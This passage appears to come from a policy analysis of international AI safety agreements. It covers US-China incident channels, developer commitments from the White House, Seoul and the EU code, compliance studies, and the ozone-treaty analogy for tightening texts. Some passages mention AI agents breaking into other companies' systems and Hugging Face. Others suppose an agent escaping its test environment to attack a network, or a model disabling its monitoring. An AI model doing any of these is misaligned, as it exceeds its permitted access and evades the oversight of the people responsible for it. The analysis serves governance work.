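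So far, starting with a broad agreement has not led to a tighter one. Other actors led the more specific texts of September and November 2026, and neither the United States nor China signed them. The New Delhi signatures apparently gave Finland, Norway and France no leverage over either country.

Governments later tightened the loose ozone agreement of 1985, but it was a treaty, so they had a legal relationship to build on. A lead actor that wants to tighten the New Delhi text would have to persuade more than 80 governments again, including those that signed because it committed them to so little.

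It could instead leave the declaration as it is and ask only the willing signatories to take on more. It would still be building a core group, but later. The broad text might still help, because a government that has endorsed the general aims can't easily dismiss the whole subject, and a core group that grows out of an open declaration looks less like a bloc.

### The United States and China first

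If most of the danger comes from models built in two countries, an agreement between them could achieve more than a hundred other signatures would. Trump seems to agree. In November 2026 he told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This probably made it easier to accept, because the two countries did not have to settle their hardest technology dispute first.

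Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. They established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. Neither leader agreed to slow AI development. Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while the United States was leading, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

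Bessent wanted the dialogue to go further. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the accounts of that meeting match less well. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to a Xinhua report carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The White House had not yet published its own account that day, according to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026).

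Bessent gave the most specific version in a television interview the next day. He said both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

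| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits, September | White House fact sheet | Foreign ministry confirmed it |
| Incident channel, September | White House fact sheet | Foreign ministry confirmed it |
| The term "super intelligence", September | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Human control, November | Bessent: humans must take part in major military decisions | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |
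| Guardrails, November | Trump: the two countries will set them up jointly | Xi: both sides should coordinate more on safety risks |

Both governments therefore confirm that they want to talk and to warn each other. Only American officials have specifically described the military agreement and the joint guardrails, and Trump gave no details of the guardrails.

In mid-November the incident channel was not yet operating, and senior officials were contacting each other directly. They apparently returned from Shenzhen without announcing a start. In September the White House had set no date, and the two sides had not decided which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a report from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom. Another practical question is whom to call. ABP Live's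 *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said most governments have no dedicated AI department.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). Trump and Xi will probably hold their fourth meeting of the year there, according to The Straits Times. Other governments may have little chance to join in. The United States has cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks, and although AI is one of three main themes, the emphasis is on innovation (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). In July, sources already described the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between the two presidents (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026).

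The argument for a core also points to a weakness in recruiting the powers first. The United States and China are among the states least willing to accept limits on their developers, so a text they write together will probably be shallow, and other governments would inherit it. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). If he is right, American negotiators will favour measures that do not slow American AI development.

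Rival governments would each want a channel for warning each other about incidents, even if they trusted each other on nothing else. If an American AI agent escapes its test environment and attacks a Chinese network, both governments are better off knowing that nobody ordered the attack. A limit on training requires more trust, because a side that broke it secretly could pull ahead.

Other disputes between the two countries could also disrupt the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American chip rules, and the two countries' trade truce expires in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The summit still went ahead, which is mildly encouraging. But the talks depend largely on the two presidents getting on well, and Trump has only two years left in office.

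### Matching the order to the commitment

A founding group works best when its members control enough of the activity covered by the commitment to make a difference by themselves, and have something that latecomers want. For a commitment to test models before release, the group needs some of the leading American developers, even if their government stays out. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have already shown that they will sign a text when a foreign government leads the effort. The founders should keep the text open to any state that accepts it, including China, and agree in advance how members can change it.

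Recruiting widely from the start makes more sense for commitments that are easy to meet and become more useful with each new member, such as a common format for incident reports. The first members don't need to be strict, because a state gains nothing by using a different format. For more demanding commitments, a broad agreement needs to let some signatories go further without everyone's consent, perhaps through duties that differ between members, so that the most reluctant signatory can't hold back the rest.

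The United States and China should be recruited first for commitments that address dangers between them, such as military AI and cyberattacks that one might wrongly think the other had ordered. They may also have to come first for any long pause in AI training, since neither is likely to pause alone. A third government can do little to speed up talks between the two, and work on other commitments should not wait for those talks to succeed.

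A lead actor such as France or Britain can recruit in a different order for each commitment. It could build a core group for testing, invite every government to adopt the same format for reporting incidents, and leave the alert channel to the United States and China. Ideally those two would also use that format, but they first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

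## Developers as signatories: why they sign and whether they comply

A coalition that wants frontier models tested before release needs the cooperation of the companies that build them, which decide what to train, when to release it and which outsiders may test it. In some ways companies are easier to recruit than states. A chief executive can sign without ratification, and without the home government signing too. The Chinese developer Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024, although China did not sign the summit's declaration.

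A company can lose its importance much faster than a state. Inflection AI was one of the seven developers that made the first commitments to the White House in July 2023. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff. Inflection signed the Seoul commitments two months later, when it had little frontier work left for them to restrain. Companies can also change owners or move their riskier work to a country with looser rules.

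An executive who holds back a finished model to honor a safety commitment has to explain the lost revenue to shareholders, who are not party to the commitment. A successor may also take the commitment less seriously.

A company that signs a commitment abroad is still subject to its home government. The Seoul signatories agreed to set their risk thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered, "as appropriate" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, reproduced by AGORA, 2024). A foreign recruiter therefore shares influence over the company with a government that may not belong to the coalition and can overrule the recruiter, as the US government did when Britain lost access to Anthropic's new model.

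Chinese companies have been hard to recruit. The creators of the Seoul commitments approached them before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions that the others did not necessarily lack interest. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made similar commitments through a domestic industry alliance.

### Reasons to sign

Companies mostly explain their signatures in press releases, which are weak evidence of motive. Their statements and actions are consistent with at least four reasons for signing.

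Signing can improve a company's reputation, especially after something has gone wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord of September 2026 after disclosing that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also signed, wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the labs' technology (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

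Some texts offer this benefit at almost no risk. In December 2026, King Charles III presented ten principles for human-centred AI that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had helped draft. One is that prudence at the frontier is common sense, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). It is hard to see how anyone could prove that a company had broken this principle.

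Companies may also hope to forestall legislation. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation after the accord. But some of the people involved wanted legislation. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said when the company signed in Seoul that the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The accord's signatories likewise accepted a sentence saying that it may make sense to turn its steps into law.

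A company that signs early can shape the standard, and if its existing practice becomes the standard, only its rivals have to change. The Seoul commitments were inspired by safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, welcomed the text as a step towards wider use of practices like her company's own framework.

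Finally, a company may want its rivals to accept the same limits. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, thanked Britain and South Korea in 2024 for "ensuring that developers globally implement the state of the art" in safety. OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer to host embedded evaluators, but in 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause that its rivals had not matched. A voluntary text gives a company only weak assurance that its rivals will accept the same limits.

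### What the companies have promised

The White House obtained its first set of commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

Each company made eight promises. It would have its own staff and outsiders attack its models to find dangers, share information about risks with governments and other companies, protect its model weights (the parameters someone would need to copy a model), and encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. It would also help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what its models can and cannot do, do research on risks to society, and develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations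 on the same issues took effect.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available. Read strictly, it required nothing of a company whose models trailed the frontier. The September version covered anything more powerful than a company's own best model.

The Seoul text of May 2024 focuses more on when a company should stop. The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

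Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below the threshold.

This is the most demanding promise in these company texts, but the companies control nearly every part of it. They set the thresholds, judge whether a model has reached one and decide whether their safeguards are good enough. They can also change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons.

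The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a one-page document, signed by President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four steps:

1. The company sets up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that stop models from hacking into systems unintentionally.
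2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose who audits it. The four steps do not require a company to hold back a model while it fixes a problem.

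On 3 December the signatories added deadlines. They agreed with US officials to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" for the board committee to have reviewed compliance by then.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
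|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 15 companies, then Apple | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies and the US president |
| Deadline | None | February 2025, for the framework | December 2026 and January 2027, added later |
| Who checks compliance | Nobody in particular | The company, which explains itself in public | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Duty to hold back a model | No | Yes, at a threshold the company sets | No |

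### The Christchurch Call

None of these texts contains duties for governments. The Christchurch Call of 2019 is the best-known earlier model for a text that gives governments duties and that companies also sign. In March that year a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and President Macron launched the call in Paris. Seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight online services joined, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter.

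The Christchurch Call of 2019 has separate lists of commitments for governments, for companies and for both together. Governments promised to enforce their laws against terrorist content and to address the causes of extremism. Companies promised to act against uploads and livestreams of such content and to report on their efforts. The Paris Call of 2026 uses the same design. France backed both calls, and American companies signed each one when their own government would not. The United States joined the Christchurch Call in 2021 under a new president.

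The Christchurch Call also led the companies to turn their existing counter-terrorism forum into an independent body with its own staff. They agreed on a protocol for alerting each other to livestreamed attacks and first used it that October, when a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

This is encouraging for incident reporting in AI, but less so for more demanding commitments such as delaying a model. A social network loses little by removing a video of a massacre, because its advertisers don't want to appear beside it.

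### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is harder to classify. Companies may choose whether to sign, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties on them either way. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, signing is one way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A developer that refuses to sign has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

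Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. Zhu (2026) adds in *Silent Revision* that they must review the framework at least every twelve months and send the office each update, with a changelog, within five business days. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

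OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. The code is voluntary, but it is worth signing because it gives companies an easier way to satisfy the regulator under the EU's AI Act. The signatures are therefore little evidence of what a company would promise without the Act. A broker like Norway could copy every clause of the code and still not offer companies this benefit.

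California uses frameworks in a similar way. Its law requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

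The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting. On weight security, 11 companies scored zero and the average was about 17 per cent, but companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, which is too high if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Some signatories largely don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

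High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 per cent for marking AI-generated content, but many got these points only because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do averaged 84 per cent, still the highest average for any promise.

All 16 companies reported on their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government. So companies did best on promises that required little of them, although secrecy could explain some of the low scores.

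### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. Twelve of the 20 signatories have published one, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

| Signatories | Number | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Already had one before Seoul | 3 | 3 |
| Other first signatories | 13 | 7 |
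| Joined in February 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

Six signatories have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Zhu still counted 12 developers with frameworks in September 2026, about 19 months after the deadline.

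In China, signing has been a poor predictor of which developers publish risk management frameworks. None of the three Chinese signatories has kept the promise. But the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that never signed, published a framework in 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Low scores by these standards are not surprising, because AI risk management is a young field. But a company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could promise a lot more.

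Companies have also weakened their frameworks. Zhu compared successive versions and found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75 per cent) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document.

The signatories had promised in Seoul to be open about such changes. Zhu checked whether each company's own account of a revision disclosed every change, including additions. The accounts did not fully disclose 64 per cent of 392 changes, or 30 per cent if a vague mention of the kind of commitment affected counts as enough. Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones. xAI gave no account for any of its four revisions, which looks like a clear breach of the Seoul text.

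The exact percentages are less certain than the counts of frameworks. Zhu worked alone with help from Anthropic's Claude models, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models' classifications often differed from his on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but were much closer to his in classifying most changes as weakenings.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

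Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in late March 2025 without the usual safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* on 9 April that critics saw this as a violation of the promises Google made in Washington and Seoul. Google's first safety report on the model came almost a month after the release. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April but did not name them.

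That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments in an open letter organised by PauseAI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google told Time magazine that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after releasing it.

Whether Google broke its promises depends on the clause. The signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, but the text sets no date for publishing the results, and PauseAI itself claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this clause. The case against Google is stronger on a more exact promise, to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all". Google did not say whether any government had tested the model, even when reporters asked.

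The British government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, took no public position on this. Asked in July 2025 to assess Google's compliance, a minister replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that its institute was in discussions with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Britain needs Google's cooperation to test models, which may make it reluctant to accuse the company.

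The institute had already struggled to get access to models. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to let it test their models before release, but three had not done so by late April 2024, according to Politico reporting cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### The cheap-talk argument

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and binds nobody. Someone who thinks that company commitments are cheap talk might argue as follows:

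1. Signing costs a company almost nothing and brings it some goodwill.
2. Nobody can make a company pay much for breaking its promise.
3. So a company will sign whether or not it intends to change, and will afterwards do only what it would have done anyway.
4. Therefore neither a signature nor later compliance shows that the commitment made anyone safer.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states may comply with most treaties because those treaties require little of them. Other scholars had observed that states mostly keep their treaties even though they are rarely punished for breaking them, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. The paper responds that more demanding terms make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger enforcement.

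Suppose breaking a promise costs a company $20 million in lost goodwill. The company will keep a promise to publish a report that costs $1 million to write, but it will break a promise to delay a model if the delay would cost $200 million. An observer who counts only kept promises might call the first commitment a success, although the delay would have done far more for safety.

Comparing signatories with other companies doesn't show whether a commitment changes behaviour, because companies that already intend to do what it asks are more likely to sign. In a hypothetical group of ten companies, five would publish a safety framework in any case and five never would. If four of the first five and one of the second five sign a commitment, 80 per cent of signatories will publish a framework, compared with 20 per cent of non-signatories, even though the commitment hasn't changed what any company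 does.

Researchers who study treaties have faced this problem too. Beth Simmons found that governments mostly kept an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions after accepting it. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, attributed much of this compliance to the kind of governments that accepted the rule.

Something similar may explain part of the White House scores. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Signing early can't be the whole explanation, since Inflection also signed in July and scored only 37 per cent. The other six July signatories, which averaged 74 per cent, all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance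 on safety frameworks. Membership may have helped them comply, or the most safety-minded companies may have been the ones that joined.

### How strong the argument is

The first premise exaggerates how easy it is to sign. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign the accord. Meta turned down the European code, and most Chinese companies stayed out of the Seoul commitments. If signing brought goodwill and had no drawbacks, they should all have signed, so they presumably saw some drawback, if only that critics could later quote the text against them.

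The second premise is mostly right. The parliamentarians could embarrass Google because it had signed a commitment, and Google did publish more after the first complaints, though it may have planned to anyway. But it never named its testers, and there is no sign that it lost customers over the affair. Embarrassment may be enough to get a late report published, but it is unlikely to make a company give up months of sales.

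Governments can later penalize broken promises by writing those promises into law. The European Union and California now require the kind of document that companies first promised voluntarily in Seoul, so the commitments may have mattered even where signatories ignored them. But a developer that risks a fine for violating its own framework has a reason to write a vague one. California's law took effect in January 2026, and Zhu found no fall afterward in the share of changes that companies left unexplained, although he could compare only eight revisions.

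The third premise is the weakest. Thirteen of the first 16 Seoul signatories had no safety framework when they signed, and seven of them later published one. The timing also suggests the promise had some effect. Over half of all frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and xAI posted its first draft on 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened. A company that was going to write a framework anyway had no particular reason to post a draft that day.

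The failures are harder to interpret. Eight of 20 signatories missed the Seoul promise, and the average White House score was only 53 per cent. Nearly all the companies would have complied if the terms had asked only for what they were already doing, so the terms required more than that from some of them. Downs and colleagues would expect some companies to fall short of such terms where nobody enforces them.

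In the 1990s, the treaty scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes offered a more forgiving explanation, arguing that states often break agreements because the terms are ambiguous or the states lack the capacity or time to comply. This fits some of the AI record. Wang and colleagues found several White House promises, such as the one to protect children, so vague that companies and the public are unlikely to read them alike. The explanation doesn't fit the missing frameworks very well, because that promise was clear, companies smaller than Samsung and IBM have kept it, and the deadline passed long ago.

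The strongest evidence against the cheap-talk argument would be a company giving up a lot of money to keep a promise. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risk exceeds an intolerable threshold could produce such evidence, but no company is known to have withheld a model for this reason alone. OpenAI has paused training and cancelled a release, but only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

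### A comparison that could settle it

A fair test would measure the same companies before and after they sign, alongside similar companies that don't. If signatories' average score rose from 40 to 60 per cent over a year while the other companies' rose from 30 to 45, signing might account for about 5 points of the signatories' 20-point rise, assuming they would otherwise have improved as much as the others. Comparing only the final scores would put the effect at 15 points, because it would include the signatories' initial 10-point lead.

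Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their figures can't show this. Someone could score the same companies as of June 2023 using archived web pages, which Zhu used to recover old versions of frameworks. However, good comparison companies are scarce. Mistral AI and xAI never signed the White House commitments, but both started in 2023, so they had no earlier record.

The European code also allows a comparison between signatories and non-signatories, because the AI Act applies to both. If signing itself makes companies more careful, Meta, which did not sign, should do worse than the companies that did. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that. Zhu found that Meta added 57 commitments to its framework in 2026, more than any other company has added in a single revision, and weakened or removed only 11. However, this is only one company, and California's law may have prompted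 the additions.

The White House accord could provide a cleaner test, since its deadlines are public. Before the December deadline, researchers could record whether each of the six signatories has an outside auditor and a board committee for AI safety, then check again in February 2027. They could compare these results with those of two non-signatories, Microsoft and Amazon, which operate under the same American laws. If only the signatories make the changes, the accord probably caused them. If all eight companies do, the result will be harder to interpret, because Microsoft and Amazon might have copied their rivals.

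Hiring an auditor is still cheap for companies this size. To test deeper commitments, an auditor would have to find a serious problem shortly before a profitable release, and the public would have to learn of it. The accord does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings.

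## From political pledges to technical terms

Most AI declarations don't specify what keeping them would involve, so governments that have signed the same one can disagree about whether they have kept it. Somebody has to decide which models a declaration covers, how to test them, and what developers must do if a test goes badly. Many governments would refuse to sign such exact terms at the outset, so a lead actor can start with a loose text and tighten it in stages, as governments did to protect the ozone layer.

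### Six steps from concern to verification

The table traces one promise, to test AI models for loss of control, through six steps. Loss of control here means a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. The quoted promises are hypothetical.

| Step | The promise | What the text must specify |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared concern | "We are concerned that people could lose control of advanced AI" | The danger |
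| 2. Listed conduct | "Developers will test frontier models for loss of control before release" | Who acts, on which models, and when |
| 3. Common report format | "Developers will report every test on the same form within 30 days" | Model version, behaviours tested, number of runs, results, recipient, deadline |
| 4. Joint test protocol | "Developers will all run the same tasks in the same way" | Tasks, tools, instructions to the model, time allowed, number of runs, scoring |
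| 5. Risk threshold with an agreed response | "If a model disables its monitoring in 1 per cent of runs or more, the developer will withhold it until it passes a new test" | The failure rate, what the developer must then do, who decides that the danger is over |
| 6. Verification | "Outside inspectors will repeat the tests and check that the released model is the one tested" | Who inspects, what access they get, what happens if their results differ |

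An omission at one step can make the next one useless. Suppose a model disables its monitoring in one run out of 100, on average. A developer that runs the test 50 times has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no failures. With 500 runs, the chance is below 1 per cent. If the text sets a failure rate but not the number of runs, a developer can pass a dangerous model by running too few tests.

On the scales of obligation, precision and delegation, the first five steps add precision and the sixth adds delegation. A coalition can take all six without a treaty. Most of the depth comes at step 5, because a threshold with an agreed response can make a developer lose months of sales, whereas a report format or a test protocol mainly takes staff and computing time.

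Coalitions don't always take the steps in order. The companies that signed in Seoul promised to set thresholds without first agreeing on a joint protocol, so "intolerable risk" can mean something different at each company.

### The argument for starting with a loose text

The case for staging runs as follows:

1. Governments will sign a loose text that they would refuse if it were exact.
2. Signing gives them staff, information and supporters, which make the next step cheaper.
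3. Someone then proposes the next step.
4. So a coalition that starts with a loose text can reach exact terms that it could not have agreed on at the start.

The first premise is plausible, and China's record is consistent with it. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministers' statement, which promised work on risk thresholds. Brazil and Ireland did the same. However, none of the three is known to have stayed out of the Seoul statement because it was more exact, and Mexico and New Zealand signed it but not the Bletchley Declaration.

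A loose text can also take the place of an exact one. Suppose voters reward a government with 5 points for doing something about AI, and the burdens of an exact commitment take away 3. The government would sign the exact text for a net gain of 2 points. Now suppose it has already earned 4 of the 5 points by signing a vague declaration that imposes no burdens. The exact text would add only 1 point and still take away 3, so the government would refuse it, and the lead actor would lose a recruit because it offered the declaration first.

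The second premise has more direct support. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain launched the first AI safety institute and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to report on the state of the science, according to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament. In Seoul, ten states and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science. Six months later, their institutes and Kenya's launched a network that described itself as building on that statement, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

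Suppose a joint test protocol is worth 6 to a government but would cost it 10, including 7 to set up an institute. The government would refuse. If it had already set up an institute because a summit made the subject prestigious, the protocol would cost only 3 more, and it would agree.

But an institute doesn't reduce what a developer loses by holding back a finished model. The mechanism should therefore work well for report formats and test protocols and poorly for thresholds with an agreed response. The staff's knowledge can also go out of date if AI advances faster than the timetable, since a protocol for chatbots is of little use once developers are selling agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks by themselves.

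The third premise is the easiest to overlook. When each summit in a series has a new host, that host decides what to propose and may have other priorities. The agenda then shifts, even if no government has formally abandoned the earlier promise.

### From Vienna to Montreal

Ozone protection is the best-known success for staging. Under the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer. They did not limit any chemical. They had tried to, but each side proposed the rule that would burden it least. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, which several of them had already done. The European Community wanted to cap production capacity, as it already did.

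The governments signed without the limits, but also adopted a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to continue the talks and call a conference on CFCs, in 1987 if possible. This bears on the argument for staging because, before going home, they had arranged for someone to propose the next step.

The conference in Montreal in September 1987 set exact terms. Industrialised countries would freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20 per cent by mid-1993 and halve it by mid-1998. These limits applied to a country's total consumption, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 (weight 1) and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8) in 1986 had a baseline of 1,400. It had to reach 700 by mid-1998, but could choose how to divide the cut between the two chemicals.

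Several things had changed in the two and a half years since Vienna. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. The news raised public concern, but the cause was still uncertain, so the negotiators relied mainly on forecasts of the effects of continued growth in CFCs. At workshops in 1986, officials and scientists from both camps reviewed the evidence and the costs of controls together, outside formal negotiations. That year, American producers, including DuPont, also came out in favour of international limits. They faced possible regulation at home that would not have applied to their European competitors.

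New evidence later led governments to tighten the limits. In March 1988 a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over populated regions too, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries to 1996. The protocol already required scientific assessments at least every four years, and it allowed a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption to tighten the limits for all parties without another round of ratification. Trade restrictions and a fund for poorer countries helped keep membership growing.

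The ozone case supports all three premises, but the Vienna Convention's loose text only partly explains the limits governments negotiated in 1987. The convention provided a forum and a date for the negotiations. The threat of American regulation, the prospect of substitutes and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole did not come from the convention, and governments might have negotiated limits that year without it.

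AI coalitions also lack two advantages that the ozone negotiators had. CFC producers could hope to sell the substitutes, so a ban did not end their business. An AI developer that withholds a model usually has nothing else as good to sell. Governments can also count tonnes of a chemical much more easily than they can measure how likely a model is to escape control.

### The summit texts from Bletchley to Paris

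The Bletchley Declaration belongs mostly at step 1. Its signatories recognised risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (UK Government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which they accepted might differ. They also affirmed that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but didn't say which tests.

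The wording became much more exact in Seoul, where ministers broke the general worry about control down into testable behaviours. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) describes how a model might get round its safeguards, manipulate and deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without human permission. The ministers also planned to share evaluation datasets and collaborate on safety testing guidelines, which would be a start on step 4.

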